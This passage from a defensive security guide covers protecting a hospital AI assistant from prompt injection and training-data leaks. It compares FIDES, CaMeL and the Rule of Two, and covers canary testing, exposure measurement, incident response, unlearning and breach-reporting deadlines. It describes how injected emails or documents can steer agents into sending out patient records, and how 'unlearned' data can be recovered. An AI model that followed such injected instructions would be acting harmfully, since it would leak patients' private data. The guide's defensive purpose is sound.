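FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, gets around this by hiding untrusted text from the main model. The software stores the text under a name, and the main model can pass that name to a tool without seeing the contents. If a task requires reading the text, a second model with no access to tools reads it. For example, a nurse might ask the assistant to check the mail for a meeting request and put any meeting in the calendar. The second model could answer only yes or no when asked whether there was a request. A malicious email could make that answer wrong, but couldn't use it to pass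 instructions to the main model. If the answer was yes, the second model would extract the date, and the software would put it in the calendar without showing it to the main model.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues designed in 2025, separates the work more strictly. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, one model receives only the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools, while a second model handles untrusted text. The interpreter tags every value with its source and permitted readers, and a policy allows or denies each tool call. The first model writes the program before the assistant reads any email, so an email can't add a step to it.

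### What these designs stop and what they cost

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo or a variant of it. AgentDojo is a set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks with planted injections. The figures below compare each system with an unprotected agent in the same study.

| System and models | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES, GPT-4o | 84% without, 50% with | 152 without, none with |
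| CaMeL, five commercial models | 21.6 points lower with CaMeL | 12.9% without, 0.2% with |
| CaMeL, 15 mostly small models | 59.4% without, 24.9% with | 2,322 of 13,935 without, 20 with |

The FIDES percentages are simple averages over the four kinds of task. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent working under the same security rules. Its completion rate was 34 percentage points lower than that of an agent under no rules. The benchmark scored three attacks on FIDES as successful, but Costa and colleagues reclassified them after checking each by hand.

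The second row comes from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), which divided each job among several agents. It measured ordinary tasks on a different benchmark, covering industrial maintenance work, and attacks on an extended AgentDojo. The loss was only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, so it seems to shrink as models improve. But the study ran CaMeL without any rules about who may read what. A hospital would need those rules and would probably complete somewhat fewer tasks with them.

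The last row, from *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026), matters to a hospital that wants to run a small model on its own computers. Small models were bad at writing CaMeL's programs, and in the worst case 68% of runs produced no working program. CaMeL also used 93,700 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for the unprotected agent.

Costs vary widely with the kind of work. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tested agents that operate a desktop computer. In those tests, 17 tasks cost $5.40 in model fees with CaMeL and $76.07 with FIDES. Costa and colleagues say they hadn't optimised FIDES for efficiency.

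These controls most restrict tasks whose next step depends on what the assistant reads. The assistant can easily plan "Summarise this letter and file it" in advance, but not "Do what this letter asks". Following instructions in a letter is also what an attacker wants the assistant to do. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 defences, found that most can't support tasks that depend on what the assistant reads, and that 33 require extra computation.

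FIDES also makes no attempt to prevent some leaks. If the assistant writes to an HIV clinic only when a test is positive, anyone who can see that it sent a message learns the result without reading it. Costa and colleagues accept this kind of leak because preventing it would block too many ordinary actions.

### Successors and products in 2026

Judging these designs only by completed tasks may be unfair. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that unprotected agents in real offices have to ask a person before doing anything important, so a fair comparison should also count those interruptions. The paper's agent, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES and tells the model the security rules so it can plan with them in mind. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of tasks without asking anyone, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and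 24.3% for an agent that asked before every important action.

PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to vouch for a document once, instead of approving each action that follows from it. If a harmless email from an untrusted source contains ten tasks, the user answers one question instead of ten. But a nurse at the hospital who vouches for a malicious letter has approved everything in it.

Kim and colleagues' FLOWSH system applies the same method to agents that run commands on a computer. It watches which files a command reads and holds back any network request that would break the rules. Compared with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee safety, FLOWSH needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed office task and 22.5 times fewer on a programming benchmark. Its completion rates were 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points lower, respectively. With approvals switched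 off, none of the 19 test attacks succeeded, even when the researchers let the attacker dictate the model's output.

Xu and colleagues' CapLite makes all security decisions in ordinary code rather than in the model. The code allows a message only if the user's own request states the recipient. None of 13,935 attacks succeeded, and CapLite used fewer tokens than the unprotected agent, but it completed only 28.1% of ordinary tasks. It also doesn't control what the assistant says in its final answer. If the hospital's software displayed images in that answer, an injection could presumably still send data out through an image.

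These methods have started to reach products. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (20 May 2026) reports that FIDES became an experimental part of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Microsoft also describes experimental support in GitHub Copilot CLI, a programming agent, and in the server that connects agents to GitHub. Neither announcement covers Microsoft 365 Copilot, so a hospital that buys its assistant ready-made may have to ask the supplier what protection it uses instead.

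A hospital that builds its own system should check the default labels first. In the Agent Framework, data from an unlabelled tool counts as trusted and public. If an engineer connects the patient records and forgets the label, the rules will let the assistant send them anywhere. FLOWSH's example settings use a safer default, where an unlabelled file is untrusted and only the user may read it.

### The Rule of Two

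Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler approach that needs no labels. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) quotes the rule, which says that within one session an agent should do no more than two of these:

- process untrustworthy input
- reach sensitive systems or private data
- change something or communicate externally

*Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*, from Blockchain.News, explains that an agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as human approval. Meta's example of an agent that needs all three is an assistant that reads a mailbox and sends replies.

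The rule closely resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but it also covers harmful changes, such as deleting records. A designer can apply it in an afternoon using only a list of the agent's tools, and a hospital would do well to ask suppliers whether their agents meet it.

Meta's diagram labels every pair of properties "Safe", which overstates the protection. As worded, the rule is meant only to avoid the worst consequences of prompt injection, and an agent with two of the three properties can still make mistakes or repeat memorised data. The rule also applies only within a single session, but an assistant can save a stranger's instruction to memory in one session and read it in another that has access to records. Anything saved from an untrusted session should therefore still count as untrusted input.

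### Filters and resistant models at their best

Filters are cheap, and some stop most known attacks. In Costa and colleagues' tests, a filter that first removed every tool the task didn't need cut successful injections from 152 to 20. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) found that rewording a document before the agent read it worked better than the study's set-up of Llama Guard 4, a commercially available filter, across three families of leading models, without making the agents refuse more legitimate work. But results depended heavily on the model, and a defence that halved successful attacks on Claude Haiku might do nothing for Llama 3.1 8B. The study included no medical tasks.

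The best result for training models to resist attacks comes from tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues. Without any added protection, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks and still completed 87% of ordinary tasks. On that evidence, a hospital could reasonably question whether CaMeL is worth losing a tenth or more of its tasks.

The reason is that those attacks were fixed in advance, while a real attacker can adapt. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that large tests with adaptive attackers have found successful attacks on every leading model examined. Filters have done no better. Kolluri and colleagues cite 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attackers got past more than a dozen filters and trained defences. Those results are about a year old, and newer models are probably harder to fool, but nobody can put a firm upper limit on how often a determined attacker will succeed.

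Information flow control and the Rule of Two work without recognising the attack, so rewording it doesn't help the attacker. They do need correct labels and a complete list of the ways data can leave the system, but the hospital can check both itself. For patient records, it makes sense to rely on these controls and add a filter and a resistant model so that fewer attacks reach them. For an assistant that handles only public information, a resistant model may be enough.

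### Three changes at the hospital

At the 60 records a minute estimated earlier, the hospital's assistant could leak 86,400 records a day if something keeps asking it questions around the clock. If questions come only as fast as a nurse asks them, it could leak at most 300 a day.

#### Removing an exit

If the hospital first turns off web images, staff hardly notice, but the loss estimate doesn't change, because the injected instructions can make the system send records by email instead. Email may even be worse, since a message can hold ten complete records and an image address only about four.

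The estimate falls only when the hospital also controls the remaining ways data can leave. It could remove outside links from replies and require a person to approve each email to an outside address. For a nurse who sends 20 such emails a day, checking each for 15 seconds would take five minutes a day. The stranger would then receive only data that someone had approved by mistake.

#### Splitting the assistant

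The hospital could instead run two assistants. One reads incoming mail and drafts replies but can't open patient records. The other searches records but can't read the mailbox or contact anyone outside. An instruction in a stranger's email then reaches an assistant that has no access to the 200,000 records.

After the split, the record assistant still reads untrusted text, because the records include intake forms and referral letters. It is safe from data theft only as long as it cannot send anything out, including by loading images. The mail assistant still has access to patients' messages in its mailbox, so it needs approval to send outside mail.

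The two assistants also mustn't pass free text to each other as instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed why with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked them to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. An instruction hidden in the database ended up in the summary, and the agent that sent messages treated the summary as part of its instructions. It also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data separately. It blocked every attack in their tests but lowered the task completion rate by a further 3.2 percentage points on average. More simply, the hospital could let the mail assistant pass on only a patient number and a choice from a fixed list of requests.

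Of the three changes, the split takes the most staff time. A nurse who wants to quote a blood result in a reply has to copy it from one assistant to the other. If copying each result takes a minute, 15 such replies a day would add 15 minutes of work.

#### Capping retrieval

A cap of 200 records per user per day limits the loss from one account to 200 a day, however fast the attack runs. An attacker extracting 60 records a minute would reach the cap in three minutes and 20 seconds, and would need at least 1,000 days instead of 56 hours to extract the whole store through one account. If the hospital took 14 days to notice, it would lose up to 2,800 records through that account.

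The retrieval software has to enforce the cap, because the model might not follow an instruction to stop. The cap covers only data retrieved through that software, so an agent that could open and upload a complete export of the records would bypass it.

A cap for each user does much less if one planted document affects many users. If 500 employees use the assistant and the attack reaches all of them, a cap of 200 records each still allows 100,000 a day to leak, and the attacker could get the whole store in two days. The hospital also needs a limit or an alarm on the total for all users.

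The cap would interrupt ordinary work if the hospital counted every record a search returned. A nurse who asks 30 questions can get back 300 records, so the assistant would stop after question 20. Counting each patient only once a day would help, since nurses tend to ask about the same patients repeatedly. Staff who reach the limit should still be able to open records in the ordinary system, so the cap doesn't delay care.

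The table gives the effect of each change on one employee's account.

| Change | Most records a stranger's email could leak in a day | Effect on staff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86,400, or 300 at a nurse's own pace | None |
| Images off | The same, by email | Missing logos and pictures |
| Images and links off, approval for outside mail | Only what somebody approves | About 5 minutes a day |
| Two separate assistants | None from the record store; the mailbox is still exposed | About 15 minutes a day |
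| Cap of 200 records | 200 | Some long searches stop early |

The staff times are assumptions, and the hospital would have to measure its own. If the hospital can make only one change, the split is the best choice because it protects the most records. The cap is the second best, because it also limits an intruder with a stolen login and a curious employee.

None of these changes affects data in the model's weights. A separate cap of 200 queries per user per day would help a little. An attacker who needs about 1,000 queries to recover a number would take five days, and harvesting records with 40,000 queries would take 200 days. But if poisoning had made a number extractable in about six queries, it would still leak within minutes.

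### Which controls affect which routes

In the table below, "stops" means the control closes the route if the hospital has set it up correctly and it covers every tool and exit. "Slows" means the control reduces the amount of data leaked, the speed of the leak or its chance of success. The first three controls apply before the assistant goes into service.

| Control | Extraction from the weights | Malicious dataset file | User asking for too much | Injected email or document |
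|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the data out | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Training on staff replies only | Slows | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Isolated worker without credentials | Nothing | Stops | Nothing | Nothing |
| Permission check before retrieval | Nothing | Nothing | Stops | Slows |
| Separate stores and models | Slows | Slows | Slows | Slows |
| Short-lived credentials | Nothing | Slows | Nothing | Nothing |
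| Allow-list for outgoing traffic | Nothing | Slows | Nothing | Slows |
| Outside images off | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Slows |
| Human approval before sending | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Slows |
| Output scanning | Slows | Slows | Slows | Slows |
| Cap on records retrieved | Nothing | Nothing | Slows | Slows |
| Cap on questions | Slows | Nothing | Slows | Slows |
| Injection filter | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Slows |
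| Model trained to resist injection | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Slows |
| Information flow control | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Stops |
| Split assistants that follow the Rule of Two | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Stops |

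## Testing the controls and responding to a suspected leak

A misconfigured control can look exactly like a working one until an attacker tries it. The hospital can test its controls first with canaries, which are fake records that reveal a leak. It needs different canaries in each place it wants to test.

| Place | Canary | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Training file | A fake message thread with a random nine-digit patient number | Query the finished model for the number |
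| Retrieval store | A fake patient's record that only one ward may read | Ask for it from an account without access, then try to make an outside email fetch and send it |
| Mailbox | A message from a fake patient | Send the assistant an email that tries to make it forward the message |

Each fake patient used as a canary should have its own number, so that investigators can trace a leaked number to its source. The fake patients must also stay out of appointment lists and bills.

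The testers then try to send each canary through every exit on the hospital's map to a server that the hospital owns but keeps outside its network. They have to keep watching that server after the conversation ends, because ReLeak's generated files sent data up to eight minutes later.

The hospital can test the exits separately from the model by having a tester write the tool calls and replies by hand. Kim and colleagues took the same approach by letting their test attacker dictate the model's output. If the canary still can't get out, the result doesn't depend on how well the model resists injection.

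### Measuring exposure

A canary in the training file may have left a trace in the model even if the model never writes it in a reply. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues defined a measure of this, called exposure, in *The Secret Sharer* (2018). The tester has the model score every number the canary could have contained and ranks them from most to least likely. Then

exposure = log₂(number of possible values) − log₂(rank of the true value)

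For a nine-digit number, there are a billion possible values.

| Rank of the true number | Exposure |
|---|---|
| 500 million | 1 |
| 1 million | 10 |
| 1,000 | 20 |
| 1 | 30 |

Each extra point of exposure halves the number of guesses an attacker needs. In Tramèr and colleagues' test with six-digit numbers, poisoning raised the median exposure from 6.8 to 12.1. The maximum exposure depends on the canary's length and is about 20 for a six-digit number, so exposures are hard to compare between canaries of different lengths.

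Scoring a billion numbers is slow, but a random sample of a million is usually enough. If the true number scores better than all of them, its exposure is probably at least 18.

A number that the model has never seen will have an exposure above 1 half the time by luck, although *Secrets Everywhere* (2026), a study of models that predict people's movements, describes an exposure of 0 as no memorisation. With 20 canaries, there is a 2% chance that at least one reaches 10 by luck. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (2023) therefore recommends comparing a group of canaries with random guessing. It also recommends calibration, which corrects for numbers that would have a high probability even if the model had not been trained on them. The hospital can do this by subtracting the base model's loss on each number from the fine-tuned model's loss.

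The same note suggests using exposure to calculate a minimum for ε, the measure of privacy in differentially private training. Suppose a supplier fine-tunes the hospital's model and claims ε = 1 for each record. If we ignore δ, each canary should have at most a 0.07% chance of reaching an exposure of 12. If 10 of 20 canaries reach it, the real ε is probably nearer 8 than 1.

How the tester writes the canary affects the result. If the patient's message contains the number and the staff reply repeats it, the model can learn to copy the number without memorising it. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) found that the way a canary embeds its secret greatly changes the risk of memorisation. For a model trained only on staff replies, the number should appear only in the reply.

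The same paper found that adding more canaries can dramatically increase memorisation, which makes it hard to draw conclusions about real records. This is also a reason not to put hundreds of canaries in a file that the hospital will use, where they would somewhat resemble the decoys in Al Mamun and colleagues' attack. It seems a sensible compromise to put a handful in the real file and use a larger set to train a test copy of the model that nobody deploys.

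### Letting the test attacker adapt

A fixed set of test prompts mostly shows whether the controls stop those prompts, so passing such a test can be misleading. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked a model for postcodes it had supposedly forgotten, and it produced nonsense. They then recovered nearly all of the postcodes by choosing a method of reading the model's probabilities that suited the way the model had been made to forget.

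The hospital's testers should therefore know which controls are in place and see each refusal, so they can adjust the next attempt. They should have a set allowance, such as two weeks or 1,000 attempts, and record how many attempts they make before the first success. The hospital should repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model or adds a feature.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the testers make n independent attempts and none succeeds. The highest success rate p that is still consistent with this result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

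(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If none of n trials leaks data, the leak rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence when n is large, so 300 clean trials put the rate below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, an attacker with 100 tries still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Trials without a success | Highest plausible success rate | Attacker's chance in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
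| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

To show that the attacker's chance is below 5%, the hospital would need about 5,800 independent trials without a leak. If the testers sent 30 slightly different versions of each of ten emails, those 300 trials might provide little more evidence than ten, and the true leak rate could still be up to 26%.

The calculation also assumes that a real attacker will choose attacks the way the testers did, which an adaptive attacker won't. Passing a test is therefore fairly weak evidence that an injection filter works, because the hospital can't test every possible email. It is stronger evidence for controls on the routes by which data can leave, since the hospital can list those routes and test each one.

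### What to log

When something does leak, the hospital has to work out what left and why. For each answer, the log should hold:

- the time, the user, the session and the question
- every passage the software retrieved, with its document number, version and source label
- every tool call with its full contents, and every change to memory
- every outgoing address in full, including those of links and images in replies
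- the reply itself, and any file the assistant generated
- the versions of the model, its training dataset, the system prompt and the search index
- what each control decided, and who approved anything that needed approval

The supplier's servers make some of these requests, so the contract should give the hospital access to the supplier's logs as well.

The logs are another store of regulated data. If 500 employees ask 30 questions a day and each question returns ten records of 2 KB, logging the full text would add 300 MB a day. In two days the log would hold more text than the 400 MB record store. Logging only document numbers and versions would take perhaps 15 MB a day. An investigator could look up the text later, provided the hospital keeps old versions of its documents.

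For replies and outgoing messages, however, the log may hold the only copy of what was sent. The hospital should encrypt these copies, let very few people read them, and keep them out of the assistant's search. Firewall logs need the same protection because they record outgoing addresses.

### Signs of a leak

| Route | Signs |
|---|---|
| Extraction from the weights | Many similar requests from one account; a reply with a patient's details that no retrieved passage or earlier message contains |
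| Poisoned training records | The same signs, starting with a new model version; an odd phrase that recurs in the requests |
| Injected email or document | An outside passage followed by a tool call nobody asked for; unusually long addresses; an answer that doesn't cite one of the passages behind it |
| Instruction saved in memory | The same unrequested tool call in several sessions, with no outside passage in them; a saved note the user doesn't recognise |
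| Malicious dataset file | The processing machine starts a command shell or reads files outside its own folder |
| User asking for too much | One account fetching patients from many wards |

Most of these signs have innocent explanations. A nurse covering two wards will open more patient records than usual, and a model can invent a name that happens to belong to a patient. A canary is much better evidence, since a model is very unlikely to produce the canary's number by chance. It can still be a false alarm if an employee pasted the canary into a chat, so the investigator should check where else the number has appeared.

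### The order of response

1. Close the exit. If the hospital knows that data left through images, it can turn images off. If it doesn't know, it should switch the assistant off and let staff use the ordinary record system. For a leak from the weights, the exit is the chat itself. Any credentials the attacker may have seen need replacing, as Hugging Face did in July.

2. Preserve the evidence. Before anyone deletes or retrains anything, the hospital should copy the logs, the model, its training file, the search index and the saved memories, and stop automatic deletion. It should ask the supplier to do the same. Staff will want to delete the malicious email at once, but it is the best evidence of what the attacker was after.

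3. Find the planted item. The investigator works back from the outgoing address to the answer that contained it, then to the passages behind that answer. A search for every other session that retrieved the same passage shows who else was affected. If the data came from the weights, lineage records identify the suspect threads and every model trained on them.

4. Remove it from the retrieval store, from memory and from other mailboxes. Somebody should then ask the original question again, with the exits still closed, to check that the item has gone.

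5. Decide what to do with the model. After an injection, the model can go back into service once the exit is fixed. If the weights leaked, the hospital has to choose between rollback, retraining and unlearning.

Steps 1 and 2 should take minutes or hours, while the last step may take weeks. Legal deadlines can start running on the first day, so the privacy officer needs to know about the suspected leak before the investigation ends.

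### Rollback, retraining or unlearning

Rollback, which means returning to an earlier version of the model, is the fastest option, but it helps only if that version was never trained on the records in question. Retraining without those records removes them completely, and it is cheap for a file of 5,000 threads. Unlearning means adjusting the existing model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on them. It appeals most to owners of very large models, who may not be able to afford retraining.

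Current evidence suggests that unlearning often hides records without removing them. Hu, Tian and colleagues invented 400 people, each with a birth year, blood type, Canadian postcode and social insurance number. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, until both could recite every detail, then tried to remove a few people's details with five unlearning methods.

Three of the methods raise the model's loss on the true answer. This makes the true answer very unlikely, so an auditor who knows this can look for it among the least likely values. For each position in a postcode, the researchers picked the least likely letter or digit, whichever the format requires. This recovered up to 97% of the characters in the supposedly forgotten postcodes, though the test covered only five people.

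A fourth method trained the model to answer "I don't know". On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error for birth years was 0.82 when the researchers asked directly, but 0.03 when they ignored the refusal and took the most likely digits. For insurance numbers, the error fell only from 0.53 to 0.33. The fifth method, negative preference optimisation, resisted better, although a wider search still got closer to the true postcodes than random guessing did.

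A model retrained without the records had nothing to recover, and its scores stayed around chance. The unlearning settings that best resisted recovery also tended to damage the model's other abilities.

These attacks need the model's probabilities for every token, which a patient using a chat service can't see. Unlearning may therefore reduce leaks from a hosted model for a while, but it is much weaker protection if the hospital gives the weights to anyone else. *SoK* (2026), a review of unlearning, found similar evidence in models that sort items into classes. Two methods had only a shallow effect on specially protected classes, and recovery attacks largely reversed that effect, while another method held up better.

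| Option | Time | What remains of the records | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Minutes | Nothing, if the older version never saw them | At once, if such a version exists |
| Retraining without them | Days, for a small file | Nothing from the file | Almost always, for a fine-tuned model |
| Unlearning | Hours or days | Often recoverable from the weights | As a stopgap, for a hosted model that is too costly to retrain |

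If the fault is in the base model, as in Zhang and colleagues' attack, retraining on a cleaned file doesn't help, and the hospital needs a different base model.

### Deciding whether to report

Under the US rules in eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information*, a use or disclosure of health information that the privacy rules don't permit is presumed to be a breach. The hospital can avoid notifying people only if it can show a low probability that the information was compromised. Its risk assessment must consider at least four factors:

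- what the information was and how easily it could identify someone
- who received it
- whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it
- how far the hospital has reduced the risk

The last three factors all look unfavorable to the hospital if an injected email sent a record to an unknown server. The hospital has a much better argument if a patient saw one sentence about somebody else, reported it and agreed to delete it.

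An exception applies when an employee sees information unintentionally, in good faith and within the scope of their authority, as long as it isn't improperly shared further. This could cover a nurse who receives a sentence from another patient's thread. Encrypting the record store probably won't help, because the assistant sends out readable text.

The burden of proof is on the hospital. If its logs don't show which records were leaked, it may have to notify everyone whose records it reasonably believes were involved, so good logs can reduce the number of people it has to notify.

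The GDPR's definition of a personal data breach includes security breaches that lead to personal data being lost, altered, or disclosed or accessed without authorisation. The hospital's European counterpart must tell its regulator unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk, and must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high.

#### When the data is in the weights

If someone steals a copy of a fine-tuned model, it isn't obvious whether they have taken personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, dealt with a closely related question in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It concluded that a model trained on personal data can't always be considered anonymous and that regulators should decide case by case. To count as anonymous, a model must pass two tests:

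- The likelihood of someone extracting the training subjects' personal data directly from the model is insignificant.
- The likelihood of obtaining such data from queries, intentionally or not, is also insignificant.

Both take into account all the means the organisation or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Regulators may consider documents on how the developer limited the data and how well the model resists attacks, so the hospital's canary tests could be useful evidence.

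None of the four questions put to the Board concerned breaches, but it seems fairly clear that if a model fails either test, its weights contain personal data and an organisation should treat a stolen copy as it would a stolen training file. A model could well fail the first test if its records have only been "unlearned".

The US definition of a breach depends on whether someone improperly acquired, accessed, used or disclosed health information, so what can be extracted from a model matters most in the US too. The definition doesn't mention model weights.

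### Deadlines in force

| Regime | Who must hear | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Regulator | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| GDPR | People affected, if the risk is high | Without undue delay |
| HIPAA, the US health privacy law | People affected | Without unreasonable delay, and within 60 calendar days of discovery |
| HIPAA | Health department, for 500 people or more | At the same time as the people affected |
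| HIPAA | Health department, for fewer than 500 | Within 60 days of the end of the calendar year |
| HIPAA | Prominent local media, for more than 500 residents of one state | Within 60 days of discovery |
| NIS2, the EU cybersecurity directive, for significant incidents | National authority | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month later |
| US defence contracts that involve controlled unclassified information | Defense Department | 72 hours after discovery, under its standard clause |

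For payment card data, the hospital's contract with its bank usually sets the deadline, which may be shorter than any of these.

HIPAA's notification period starts on the first day that any employee or agent of the hospital, other than the person who committed the breach, knew of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. It could therefore start when an alert arrives over a weekend, even if nobody reads it. An AI supplier that handles the records as a business associate has up to 60 days of its own to tell the hospital, so the contract should set a much shorter limit.

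Two proposed reforms have caused some confusion about these deadlines. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus would extend the GDPR's 72 hours to 96 and, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*, require a report to the regulator only when the risk is high. The proposal is not yet law. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reported in October that talks between the member states and the European Parliament would start once the Parliament had agreed its position. The member states want a reporting point in each country instead of the single EU one the Commission proposed.

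A lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026) expects the extra day to make very little difference for most companies, because first reports have to be brief. The higher threshold could matter more, since companies would no longer have to report many small leaks.

In the US, the health department proposed a stricter HIPAA Security Rule in January 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS updates HIPAA rulemaking timeframes* (2026) reports that the department has moved the final rule's expected date from May 2026 to July 2027 and now lists it under "long term actions". The existing rule still applies. The proposal would require encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards", but the EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) objects that the proposal doesn't define or name the authorities behind such requirements.

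A separate change to the HIPAA Privacy Rule arrived in November. *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps* (Hughes, 2026) reports that it will give patients their records faster. The breach provisions above are from the text in force on 4 June 2026, so a privacy officer should check them against the new rule.

### A canary in a stranger's chat

Suppose the hospital put ten canary threads in its fine-tuning file, threads-2026-04, and trained assistant-4 on it. On 14 September 2026, the hospital offered assistant-4 to patients as a chat service, against the advice to keep such models away from outsiders. At 2 a.m. on Saturday 3 October, the output scanner flags a reply containing one of the ten fake patient numbers, but nobody reads the alert until 9 a.m. on Tuesday.

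The privacy officer shuts down the chat service immediately and has the logs, the model and the training file copied. The chat service has no retrieval store, and the number appears nowhere in the user's messages or in any other system, so it must have come from the model's weights. The user registered under a false name and sent 1,900 similar messages over two nights.

The canary's appearance isn't a reportable breach, because the patient doesn't exist. But it shows that the model can reveal text from its training file to a stranger, so the hospital has to find out whether real patients' text leaked too. The hospital compares all 40,000 replies since the launch with the 5,000 threads. It finds passages from 14 real threads, and nine of them identify the patient, mostly through names that the masking software missed.

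The hospital should notify those nine patients. For the other five, it needs either a sound argument that the text couldn't identify anyone or a written risk assessment showing a low probability of compromise. If it has neither, it should notify them as well.

Counting from the unread alert on 3 October, the last possible day to send the letters is 2 December, though waiting that long would be hard to justify for so few. Because fewer than 500 people are affected, notice to the health department is due by 1 March 2027. A European hospital that became aware of the breach at 9 a.m. on Tuesday would have to notify its regulator by 9 a.m. on Friday, probably before the comparison was finished. The GDPR allows it to send a short first report and add details later.

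Models leak after ordinary fine-tuning too, so the leak doesn't prove that anyone poisoned the file. The hospital measures the exposure of all ten canaries and finds six above 20, which suggests that the model memorised a good deal. It then retrains a test copy on the canaries and only those threads from patients whose identity it has confirmed. If the exposures stay as high, poisoning isn't needed to explain the leak. If they drop sharply, the excluded threads are worth examining more closely.

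Rolling back to assistant-3 would be a mistake, because the lineage records show that it was trained on the same file. The intake chatbot was also trained on that file indirectly, so the hospital takes it offline too. Staff go back to using retrieval with the supplier's base model, which was never trained on the threads. The hospital then retrains the staff assistant on a file with the missed names and the old canaries removed, and gives the patient chat a model that wasn't trained on any threads.

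Before release, it tests both models for the ten old numbers. If neither was trained on them, about half the numbers should have an exposure below 1. A score near 20 would mean that a copy of the old file had been included in the training data again.
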